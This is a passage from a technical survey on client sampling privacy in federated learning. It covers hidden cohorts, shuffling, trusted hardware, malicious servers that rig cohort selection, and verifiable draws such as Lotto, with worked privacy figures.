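Unselected clients still save computation because they do not train, but they no longer save bandwidth. In example A, the server receives 1,000 messages per round instead of 100. In example B, it receives a million instead of 1,000. Clients also have to disguise their timing, since an instant reply would reveal that a client had not trained. The server can still see which clients are available.

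The dummies also add noise to the sum. If every client in example A adds noise with standard deviation $5C$, where $C$ is the clipping length, the noise in the sum has standard deviation $5C\sqrt{1000} \approx 158C$. With only the 100 selected clients, it would be $50C$, a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ smaller.

This extra noise cancels the benefit of hiding the cohort. Without dummies, the 100 selected clients could each raise their noise from $5C$ to $15.8C$. The noise in the sum would again be $158C$, and even though the server knows the cohort, $\mu$ for an average client would be about 0.28, versus 0.29 with dummies. Using dummies takes ten times as many messages for the same accuracy and almost the same privacy. Their remaining advantage is that clients that happen to take part unusually often are no more exposed than the others.

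Secure aggregation avoids the extra noise. Unselected clients can send zeros, which the masks make indistinguishable from real updates, and all 1,000 clients can add part of the noise. If each adds about $0.16C$, the sum has noise of $5C$, as before. (If each added the $0.5C$ intended for a cohort of 100, the noise would again be $\sqrt{10}$ times too large.) The participation matrix then contains only ones, so the server cannot use it to separate clients' updates. Lam and colleagues reconstructed hidden participation matrices from sums, but they needed participation counts that this server would not have.

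Talwar, Jina and colleagues (2023), in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis*, considered sending zeros and rejected the idea for large populations. Sending zeros requires as much communication and server computation as full participation, which offers nearly the same privacy as hidden sampling. Zeros are more practical for a consortium of 20 hospitals, where ten extra messages per round add little communication and local training may take a lot of computation.

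### Random check-ins

Phones connect when it suits them, so a server cannot draw uniformly from the whole population. Balle, Kairouz and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Amplification via Random Check-Ins*, get around this by having each client choose a random time to take part:

1. The server divides training into $m$ time slots.
2. Each client decides with probability $p_0$ to take part, and if so picks one slot at random.
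3. In each slot, the server chooses one of the clients that have checked in, sends it the current model and turns the others away.
4. The chosen client returns a gradient with enough noise to satisfy differential privacy by itself, with parameter $\varepsilon_0$.
5. If nobody has checked in, the server uses a dummy gradient that contains only noise.

Their main theorem assumes that all clients use the same $p_0$ and choose among all $m$ slots, and that the noise gives pure differential privacy, with no allowance $\delta$ for failure. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the whole sequence of models then has $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ differential privacy with

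$$\varepsilon = p_0(e^{\varepsilon_0} - 1)\sqrt{\frac{2e^{\varepsilon_0}\ln(1/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{p_0^2\, e^{\varepsilon_0}(e^{\varepsilon_0}-1)^2}{2m}$$

For $\varepsilon_0 < 1$ and $\delta < 0.01$, this is at most $7p_0\varepsilon_0\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/m}$. The table gives values from the full formula for 1,000 clients and 200 slots, with $\varepsilon_0 = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

| $p_0$ | Average arrivals per slot | Expected empty slots | $\varepsilon$ |
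|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 74 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 16 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.98 |

A lower $p_0$ improves privacy but wastes more slots on dummy gradients. If every client checks in, the theorem provides almost no amplification, and the server turns away about four clients in five.

The formula does not contain the population size, which a phone operator may not know. The guarantee also doesn't require clients to be available throughout training. Balle and colleagues prove a similar result for clients that become available one after another, each for a limited period, and choose a slot within it. In another version, the server averages the gradients of everyone who checks in, which wastes less work but weakens the guarantee somewhat.

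The requirement for pure differential privacy is a serious limitation because the usual Gaussian noise does not satisfy it. Balle and colleagues extend the theorem to Gaussian noise by replacing $\varepsilon_0$ with $8\varepsilon_0$ in the formula. With $p_0 = 0.2$, the resulting bound is 0.12 at $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$, which is worse than no amplification, and in the millions at $\varepsilon_0 = 1$.

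Random check-ins hide nothing from the server. Balle and colleagues assume that the server is trusted and that outsiders cannot detect its communication with clients. In the first row of the table, the privacy guarantee against people who see only the models has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.19. The guarantee against the server has an $\varepsilon$ of 1, because the server knows who checked in and receives the chosen client's gradient.

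### Shuffled check-ins and network shuffling

Liew, Hasegawa and Takahashi (2022), in *Privacy Amplification via Shuffled Check-Ins*, protect clients against the server by adding a shuffler, a separate service that removes names and mixes up the messages. When the server asks for contributions, each client privately decides at random whether to take part. Those that do send noisy updates through the shuffler, which passes them to the server as an anonymous batch.

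The server can still count the messages. The count reveals nothing about a client's data if the coin flip is independent of the data. But it complicates the proof, because the protection from shuffling depends on the number of messages. Liew and colleagues found that an earlier analysis had overlooked this. Their analysis averages over every possible number of participants, and they also provide a numerical method for Gaussian noise.

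They give a simpler bound as a baseline. If each message in example B has $\varepsilon_0 = 1$, this bound gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0013 per round against the server, at a $\delta$ below $10^{-8}$. Hidden sampling alone would give 0.0017, so most of the benefit comes from keeping the cohort secret.

Clients now have to trust the shuffler not to tell the server who took part. In *Network Shuffling*, Liew, Kato and colleagues (2022) describe weaknesses in the two usual designs. A shuffler on a sealed processor may leak information through side channels, such as timing or patterns of memory access. A chain of relays may fail to hide the senders if somebody watches the traffic going in and out and matches messages by time. Clients can send extra messages to disguise the real ones, but this uses more bandwidth.

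In network shuffling, clients mix the messages themselves. Each client adds noise to its update and encrypts it so that only the server can read it. The client then sends the result to a randomly chosen neighbour, under a second layer of encryption so that only that neighbour can receive it. The neighbour passes it on in the same way. After a fixed number of steps, each client delivers whatever it holds to the server, which knows who delivered an update but not who computed it.

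The number of steps needed grows with $\ln N$ and is larger in poorly connected networks. In a well-connected network of 1,000 clients, about 14 steps might be enough. For a model with a million four-byte parameters, each client would then send about 56 MB per round instead of 4 MB.

The protection requires that clients do not collude and that nobody analyses the traffic. If either assumption fails, only its own noise may protect a client. Traffic analysis is especially concerning in the paper's main example, a messaging app, because the company that collects the updates may also carry the messages. Liew and colleagues suggest hiding the updates among ordinary messages, but a 4 MB update would be easier to spot than a short text.

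Network shuffling hides which client computed an update, but hiding which clients were sampled also requires the unselected clients to relay and deliver messages. Otherwise, their absence would reveal that they were not selected.

### Recognising clients without their names

Removing names does not hide a client if the server can recognise it from its updates. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* tested this with motion-sensor data as a stand-in for data from connected vehicles. The dataset contains 10,299 measurements from 30 people performing six activities. The study divided the data among ten simulated clients, all of which sent an update in each of 20 rounds.

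The server had the senders' names for the 80 updates from the first eight rounds. It scaled every update to the same length, summarised it in 50 numbers and trained classifiers to recognise the senders. It then used the classifiers to predict who had sent each of the 120 updates from the last 12 rounds. All three types of classifier were nearly 100% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing.

In the main test, the clients had different mixes of activities. Accuracy was also nearly 100% when each client had data on only two activities. The other splits gave clients different amounts of data, different sensor noise or a random share of all the data. The abstract reports near-perfect accuracy for all five splits, but for the random split the detailed results report only that the attack beat guessing in early rounds. Differences between clients' data therefore seem to be the main reason the attack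 can recognise them, and real clients' data usually differs.

The study also tested several defences. In the next table, the noise is given as a multiple of the clipping length.

| Defence | Senders identified | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 100% | 94.4% |
| Clipping only | 12.7% | 94.4% |
| Clipping and noise of 0.1 | 14.8% | 93.0% |
| Clipping and noise of 0.2 | 16.4% | 89.6% |
| Clipping and noise of 1.0 | 14.8% | 38.2% |
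| A separate model for each group of three clients | 33% | 92% |

These results need replication. Clipping changes only the length of an update, and the attack had already scaled all updates to the same length, so clipping alone should have made little difference. The result for groups matches guessing within a group of three, although the attack had distinguished clients almost perfectly without groups. The formal guarantees are also weaker than reported. For noise of 0.1 over 20 rounds, the study lists an $\varepsilon$ of 296, but its formula gives about 1,200.

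The attack had favourable conditions, with only ten clients and eight named updates from each. A server that never had any names would have to group similar updates and then identify the sender in some other way, such as from a hospital's known specialism. This would be much harder in example B, where the average client sends two updates and there are a million possible senders. The study lists its small scale and lack of real vehicle data as limitations, and it did not test colluding or adaptive attackers.

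Whether a little noise prevents the server from recognizing a client depends on what the server already has. Suppose that a client sends the same update of length $C$ in two rounds, with a million entries and fresh noise of $0.1C$ in each entry. To check whether the two messages match, the server can multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. The shared update contributes $C^2$ to the sum, but random variation is about $10C^2$, too large for the server to detect the match. If the server has a clean copy of the update from an earlier round and compares a noisy message with that, the variation falls to about $0.1C^2$ and the match is obvious.

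Without noise, removing names provides no formal privacy guarantee. Proofs for shuffling start from the privacy of each message, $\varepsilon_0$, and strengthen it, but an exact update has no finite $\varepsilon_0$. Once the server recognises the sender, it knows that the client took part and can run gradient inversion on the client's exact update, just as if the name were attached.

### Two servers and an anonymous relay

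Talwar and colleagues, who developed their design at Apple, hide both the names and the individual updates. The server publishes a "recipe" that contains the sampling rate, the amount of noise and the minimum cohort size. A phone then does the following:

1. It flips a coin to decide whether to take part.
2. If it does, it adds its share of the noise to its update and splits the result into two random-looking parts.
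3. It encrypts each part for a different server and sends both through a relay that hides its identity.
4. The two servers separately add up the parts they receive, and combine their totals only if enough phones contributed.

For example, if the noisy update is 12 and the arithmetic wraps around at 100, one server might receive 57 and the other 55. These add up to 112, which wraps to 12, but each part is uniformly random on its own.

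Each phone also sends an anonymous token proving that it is a genuine device and has not already contributed. One organisation checks the device, and another issues the token without learning which phone it is for. Phones request tokens at random times and store them, so the time of a request does not reveal when a phone takes part.

The security proof covers an attacker who controls one of the two servers and up to half the minimum cohort. If the relay and tokens work as intended, the attacker learns only the number of messages and the sum over a random set of phones. Unselected phones can approximately hide the number of messages by occasionally sending dummies. About $1/\varepsilon$ dummies per round are enough, or ten for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, however large the population.

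Talwar and colleagues calculate the benefit for a sampling rate of 2%, 2,500 rounds and a noise multiplier of 5.1. At $\delta = 10^{-8}$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.8 if the cohort is hidden and 8.3 if the server knows it. Hiding the cohort this way requires no additional noise and no messages from most unselected phones, so it avoids the main drawbacks of dummy messages.

Hiding who takes part also makes it safer for clients to select themselves according to their data. Suppose a company wants to know which errors occur on its phones, but most phones have none. It would learn more if phones with an error reported more often, but a server that saw which phones reported could infer which ones had an error. In simulations by Talwar and colleagues, hiding the participants made this kind of selection compatible with differential privacy, and the resulting statistics were more accurate than those from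 uniform sampling.

If the two servers collude, they can read the individual noisy updates, though the relay still hides who sent them. Each client adds only a small share of the noise, so its update might be recognisable. Clients therefore have to trust that at least one server is honest and that the relay doesn't reveal who sent a message.

### Sampling inside trusted hardware

A sealed processor (a trusted execution environment) could make the draw in place of the clients. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's design. Before uploading anything, a phone receives a policy that lists every program allowed to process its data, along with hardware-signed evidence of which code holds the decryption keys. If the phone accepts both, it uploads its data in encrypted form. The sealed program that holds the keys releases them only to the listed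 programs, each for a limited number of uses. Only the final result, with noise added, leaves the system unencrypted.

One of those programs could select a sample using random numbers that the operator cannot see, and outsiders could check the selection method in the published code. If phones upload updates, every available phone would have to upload one in each round, as with dummy messages. If they upload encrypted training data instead, the program could draw a new sample for each round without further messages from the phones.

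The sample must also stay hidden while the program fetches the data. The operator runs the storage, so it can see which encrypted uploads the program requests. This is why Daly and colleagues did not claim privacy amplification for Gboard in 2026. To hide the sample, the program would have to read every upload in every round or use a method that disguises its requests.

The first version of Eichner and colleagues' system does not cover attacks that exploit memory access patterns, timing, message sizes or processor flaws, nor does it cover physical attacks. Clients therefore have to trust the chip manufacturer, initially AMD. Eichner and colleagues argue that an attack could succeed undetected only if both the hardware and the operator failed. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2026) adds audits by clients to a hardware-based system for DP-FTRL,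 an algorithm that has to preserve information between rounds.

### What is in use in 2026

The methods differ in what they hide and whom clients have to trust.

| Method | Hidden from the server | Whom or what clients must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise from unselected clients | Which messages contain updates | Their own software |
| Zeros under secure aggregation | Who contributed, and individual updates | The protocol, and other clients to add noise |
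| Random check-ins | Nothing | The server |
| Shuffled check-ins | Who took part | The shuffler |
| Network shuffling | Who computed each update | Other clients, and the absence of traffic analysis |
| Two servers and a relay | Who took part, and individual updates | One of the two servers, and the relay |
| Sealed processors | Individual updates, and the sample if data requests are disguised | The chip manufacturer |

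Companies have deployed parts of these designs, mostly to collect statistics. Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* describes a system that has helped choose photos for iPhone users since iOS 16. Each participating phone randomly selects one pair of a place and a type of photo, adds noise and splits the result between two servers. With cohorts of 150,000, Apple estimated the frequencies of 4.5 million pairs. Apple attributes the privacy guarantee to noise and aggregation, not to a secret sample. MacStories' *Apple Is Using Differential Privacy to Improve Apple Intelligence* quotes Apple as saying that, for its text features, it polls phones at random and they answer anonymously, with noise.

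Google first used sealed processors for statistics in Gboard and later in its Recorder app, according to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. The Gboard system finds new words that people type. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* acknowledges that the system's guarantees depend on the processors working correctly.

*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, by Gascón and Raykova, announced a system in May 2026 that no longer depends on the hardware alone. Each phone sends a single encrypted message, and the sealed processor adds the messages up without decrypting them. Small committees of phones then help decrypt the total, with noise added. The system is meant to protect individual data even if the hardware fails, because, Gascón and Raykova explain, researchers regularly find new side channels in sealed processors.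 Google is introducing it for SafetyCore, an Android service that supports on-device safety features such as warnings about unwanted content. The system hides each phone's data, but Google does not present it as a way to hide who took part.

In 2024, Daly and colleagues still listed verifying a server's differential privacy guarantees in model training as an open challenge. Google's current training system for Gboard addresses much of this with sealed processors and published code, but it does not hide from the server which clients were sampled.

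## When the server controls who is selected

Unlike an honest-but-curious server, a malicious one can choose the cohort to its own advantage. Any protection that relies on a random cohort therefore requires the server to sample honestly, which clients usually cannot check. They communicate only through the server, and Kairouz and colleagues pointed out in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) that clients have no clear way to set up secure channels of their own.

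In the simplest manipulation, the server acts alone and selects one client more often than it should. In example A, an honest server selects a given client in about 20 of 200 rounds, but a malicious one could select it in all 200. If the cohort jointly adds noise with a multiplier of 5, as in the earlier calculations, then $\mu$, the measure of privacy loss under Gaussian noise, rises from 0.89 to 2.8 for that client. The server's best guess between two possible datasets is then right 92% of the time instead of 67%.

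### An honest draw and a rigged one

Secure aggregation and jointly added noise protect a client only if enough other clients in its cohort are honest. A server can isolate a target's contribution by filling the rest of the cohort with colluding clients. In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023), Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues demonstrated this attack against a system that used both protections. They attribute the weakness to an imbalance of power, because clients get little assurance about who else the server selects.

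Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 clients collude with the server. A random cohort of 100 contains one of them on average, and five or more in about one draw in 300. A random draw would practically never produce a colluding majority, but a server that picks freely could fill the whole cohort with colluding clients. Jiang and colleagues use a population like this to show that an honest majority among all clients does not guarantee an honest majority in each cohort.

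Extra devices can be added to a real system. Boenisch and colleagues cite a research project in which Google staff added 189 devices of their own to Gboard's live training. That would be less than 3% of a cohort of 6,500, the size Gboard has used, but more than enough to fill a cohort of 100. Boenisch and colleagues acknowledge that such devices cost money. They also consider an attack by a company's own employees, since two or three people can often approve a change to its code. The attackers would be hard to notice if they misbehaved in only a few rounds and left the rest of the training intact.

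### Missing noise

Colluding clients can do damage well before they fill a cohort, by leaving out their share of the joint noise.

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect in a system where 700 clients trained a model on handwritten characters over 50 rounds, with 70 clients in each round. They planned for an $\varepsilon$ of 6. When 40% of participants omitted their noise, the actual $\varepsilon$ was 11.8. The remaining noise had 60% of the planned variance, which is 77% of the planned standard deviation because $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$. But $e^\varepsilon$, the factor by which one client's participation may change the probability of an outcome, rose from about 400 to about 133,000.

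The next table applies the same reasoning to a client in example A that takes part 20 times. $C$ is the clipping length.

| Clients omitting noise, out of 100 | Noise in the sum | $\mu$ | Server's best guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5C$ | 0.89 | 67% |
| 1 | $4.97C$ | 0.90 | 67% |
| 40 | $3.87C$ | 1.15 | 72% |
| 99 | $0.5C$ | 8.94 | practically 100% |

The second row shows what an honest draw would give with 1% of clients compromised, and the loss of privacy is negligible. In the last row, the target is the only honest client in the cohort.

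Clients can compensate for missing noise if they know how much could be missing. If at most ten members of a cohort of 100 will collude, each client can add 1/90 of the required variance instead of 1/100. This raises the standard deviation of the total noise by only 5% when no one colludes. Without a reliable limit, each client has to add the full required variance itself, which makes the sum ten times as noisy. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise to protect themselves.

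### How Lotto makes the draw verifiable

Lotto (Jiang et al., 2024) provides such a limit. Each client makes its own draw and proves the result to the other participants using a verifiable random function, which turns a secret key and a public input into a number that looks random. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the client computed the number correctly. Each pair of key and input has only one valid number, so a client cannot redraw until it gets a better one.

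A round works as follows:

1. The server announces the round number and the size of the population. A client refuses to continue if the population is smaller than its own minimum.
2. Each client computes its random number from its secret key and the round number.
3. Clients whose number falls below a public threshold send the number and its proof to the server. The others stay out.
4. The server picks $K$ of these candidates and sends all $K$ the full list of participants, with their numbers and proofs.
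5. Each participant checks that the list has $K$ entries, including its own, that the round number is new, and that every number is valid and below the threshold.
6. Each participant signs the list, and the server passes on the signatures so that everyone can confirm they received the same list. A client that finds a discrepancy withdraws.

If the numbers run from 0 to 1, the threshold is $\alpha K/N$, where $\alpha$ is about 1.3. For a cohort of $K = 100$ from $N = 100{,}000$ clients, this is 0.0013. A client that draws a number below the threshold, such as 0.0009, becomes a candidate. A colluding client that draws 0.4 does not, and it cannot pretend to have drawn a lower number.

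The factor of 1.3 is there because the number of candidates varies. With a threshold of exactly $K/N$, the server would have fewer than 100 candidates in almost half of all rounds. With the higher threshold it has 130 on average, and fewer than 100 in less than one round in 200. It has to abandon those rounds. (The factor would have to be larger for small cohorts. With a target of ten, the server would fall short in about one round in six.)

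The participants then run secure aggregation only with the clients on the signed list, so the server gains nothing by adding colluding clients later. Jiang and colleagues leave open how to ensure this for other kinds of protocol.

### How many colluding clients can get in

The server still decides which surplus candidates to drop, and it could drop only honest ones. If $c$ clients collude, an average of $\alpha K c/N$ of them become candidates. Even if the server keeps them all, their expected share of the cohort is therefore at most about

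$$\frac{\alpha c}{N}$$

With 1% of the population compromised, this is 1.3%. The same freedom lets the server keep a particular honest client whenever that client becomes a candidate. In example A, the client would take part about 26 times instead of 20, while a server with full control could make it take part 200 times.

The bound depends on the population size that the server announces, because that number sets the threshold. The table shows how announcing a false size would affect the bound if the population really has 100,000 clients, 1,000 of them colluding, and the cohort size is 100.

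| Announced population | Threshold | Candidates | Colluding candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0013 | 130 | 1.3 |
| 50,000 | 0.0026 | 260 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 1,300 | 13 |
| 2,000 | 0.065 | 6,500 | 65 |

If the server could announce a population of 2,000, it could assemble a colluding majority from valid draws. The clients' minimum population size rules this out. With a minimum of 50,000, the colluding share would average at most 2.6%. Clients do not need to count the population themselves, because a server that overstates it only ends up with too few candidates.

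Jiang and colleagues also bound the probability of an unlucky draw, since an average does not rule one out. In their example, 1,000 of 200,000 clients collude and the cohort has 200 clients. The chance that more than ten of those 200 collude is about one in eight million. With the same noise, they calculate an $\varepsilon$ of 1.8 with Lotto and 265 if the server can choose the cohort freely.

Lotto's overhead is modest. With 700 clients and cohorts of 70, it lengthened a round by at most 10% and increased the time each participant spent by up to 40%. For a language model, it added 1.3 MB to 6.56 GB of network traffic. The lists grow with the cohort, and each participant needs a copy. At a similar size per entry, a cohort of 6,500 would need roughly 1.7 MB per participant, still small compared with most models.

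### The key registry

Lotto relies on a registry of clients' public keys that the server does not control. The registry also generates the keys for the random draw, so that colluding clients cannot search for favourable ones. A dishonest registry could therefore compute all the clients' numbers in advance and pass them to the server.

The registry also has to keep out invented clients. Lotto keeps the share of colluding clients in a cohort close to their share of the population, even when that share is large. To get a majority in a cohort of 100 from an announced population of 100,000, the server would need about 39,000 colluding clients rather than 51. Jiang and colleagues argue that so many identities would be too expensive, citing a Hong Kong certificate that requires a personal identity card. Few keyboard users would accept such a check, so a phone system would probably have to verify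 devices instead.

A consortium of 20 hospitals that all join every round hardly needs any of this.

### A fair draw does not hide the cohort

A verifiable draw proves that the server did not rig the selection, but it does not hide who was selected. In Lotto, the server and every participant receive the full list of participants. In example A, $\mu$ for an average client is therefore still about 0.89, the figure for a known cohort, rather than the 0.29 that a secret cohort would give. The privacy calculation by Jiang and colleagues accordingly depends on how often the most frequently selected client takes part.

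Lotto does hide the outcome before the draw, because clients use secret keys and the server learns their numbers only as they report them. In an alternative version, the server computes each client's number from that client's public key. This is just as easy to check, but the server can work out every future round in advance and see which clients will qualify most often. It could then keep one of those clients every time it qualifies. In the example with an $\varepsilon$ of 1.8, the alternative raises $\varepsilon$ to 2.3.

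Fair random selection also doesn't prevent the server from comparing rounds. Lotto stops the server from choosing two cohorts that differ by a single client, but the linear-system attack on secure aggregation also works when the server selects cohorts honestly at random. Training with a small population over many rounds therefore still requires fixed groups of clients or added noise.

Hiding who participates does not guarantee that they were selected fairly. In Apple's design with two servers and an anonymous relay, each phone decides at random whether to take part, and a colluding phone could ignore the result and always take part. Anonymity makes this hard to detect, so the design must check devices to limit the number of fake phones. A system could in principle both hide participation and prove a fair draw if clients could prove that they had drawn a low enough number without revealing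 their keys. Lotto could not simply adopt such proofs, because its participants need one another's keys for secure aggregation.

### Selecting useful clients without letting the server cheat

Many servers are more likely to select clients with fast devices or a high training loss. These measures are difficult to verify, and colluding clients can lie about them. Lotto approximates this kind of selection by letting the server exclude the worst-scoring clients and then drawing at random from the rest. When Jiang and colleagues excluded the bottom 20% of clients by speed or data quality, training reached its target 1.6 to 3 times as fast as with purely random selection.

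The server could misuse this step to exclude honest clients. If 5% of clients collude and the server removes 75% of the population, all of them honest, the colluding share rises to 20%. Excluding only 20% would raise it to 6.25%.

*AdRo-FL* (Hossain, Aljoby and colleagues, 2025) criticises Lotto because participants cannot check this first step. In its system, each client signs its score, and the server broadcasts the ranked list with the signatures. The top 80% then enter a verifiable random draw. The paper reports that training converged up to 1.85 times as fast as with selection methods without this protection.

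The signatures prevent the server from altering an honest client's score, but a colluding client can still sign a false score of its own. The broadcast also reduces privacy, because other clients now receive information that would otherwise have gone only to the server. Each score combines a client's loss, the length of its gradient and the size of its dataset.

For organisations with several branches, Hossain and colleagues propose a rule that needs no randomness. The server must select either no clients from a branch or at least a minimum number, and a branch representative checks this every round. Each selected client's update is then always hidden within a round among updates from branch members it trusts. A minimum number alone does not stop the server from comparing rounds with slightly different members. The fixed groups proposed by So and colleagues were designed to prevent such comparisons.

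### Public randomness and sealed processors

Some recent protocols use verifiable draws to choose helpers for the cryptography rather than clients for training. *NOMAI* (2026) takes its randomness from a public beacon, a service that regularly publishes fresh random numbers. These determine two values, $a$ and $b$, which give client $i$ the position

$$\pi(i) = (ai + b) \bmod N$$

where $a$ and $N$ have no common factor. With ten clients, numbered 0 to 9, and $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, client 0 gets position 4, client 1 gets position 7 and client 2 gets position 0. If committees have five members, the first consists of clients 2, 9, 6, 3 and 0.

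Anyone can repeat this calculation, so clients don't need to send proofs, but the membership is completely public. The members' numbers are also evenly spaced (each is seven after the last, wrapping around from 9 to 0), so colluding clients must not be able to choose their own numbers. *Armadillo* (2025) also depends on a committee of helpers in which not too many members collude. It suggests choosing the committee with either a beacon or a sampling protocol that works without one.

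A sealed processor could make the draw, but its operator still controls which messages reach it and may be able to return it to an earlier state. *DIST-FL* shows that this is enough to bias the selection, even though the code inside runs correctly. As a defence, it spreads the work over several servers with sealed processors, which keep a shared record that none of them can rewrite. The servers also compare which clients' updates they have received, so that one operator cannot leave some out without being noticed. The researchers tested the system with up to 3,400 clients.

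Takagi and Hasegawa use a single sealed processor that randomly chosen clients audit. A malicious server would need colluding clients among the auditors to get a false record approved, and the paper gives an example failure probability of about one in 100 million. They chose a training method that needs no amplification partly because secure random selection is hard to implement against a malicious server.

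### What deployed systems let clients check

Deployed systems show little sign of letting clients verify selection. In 2024, Daly and colleagues called resilience to fake clients a critical challenge for verifiable privacy, and Eichner and colleagues described it as a major unsolved problem for cryptographic secure aggregation. Google's newer systems offer evidence about what happens to data after a phone uploads them. Google Research says outsiders can inspect all the privacy-relevant server software in its system for discovering new words, and Gascón and Raykova describe giving participants proof about the aggregation.

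Research on verification has a similar emphasis. Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 13 systems that produce checkable evidence about federated training. Ten of them cover whether the server combined the updates correctly. Only two cover whether it admitted the right set of updates, although Rizzini and colleagues rate this as one of the easier properties to implement. This property concerns only updates that clients have already submitted, so it doesn't cover how the server chose the clients. Rizzini and colleagues also found that none of the 13 systems fully resolves the problem of fake clients, and they suggest verifying identities or limiting participation.

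Verifying that clients were drawn fairly matters less when a sealed processor adds all the noise, because colluding clients cannot weaken the protection by leaving out their share. A client keeps its differential privacy guarantee even if every other client in its cohort is fake, provided that the privacy calculation does not assume a secret or random sample. Google claims no privacy amplification from sampling for its current Gboard training system, so the system's guarantee depends much more on the hardware than on a fair draw.
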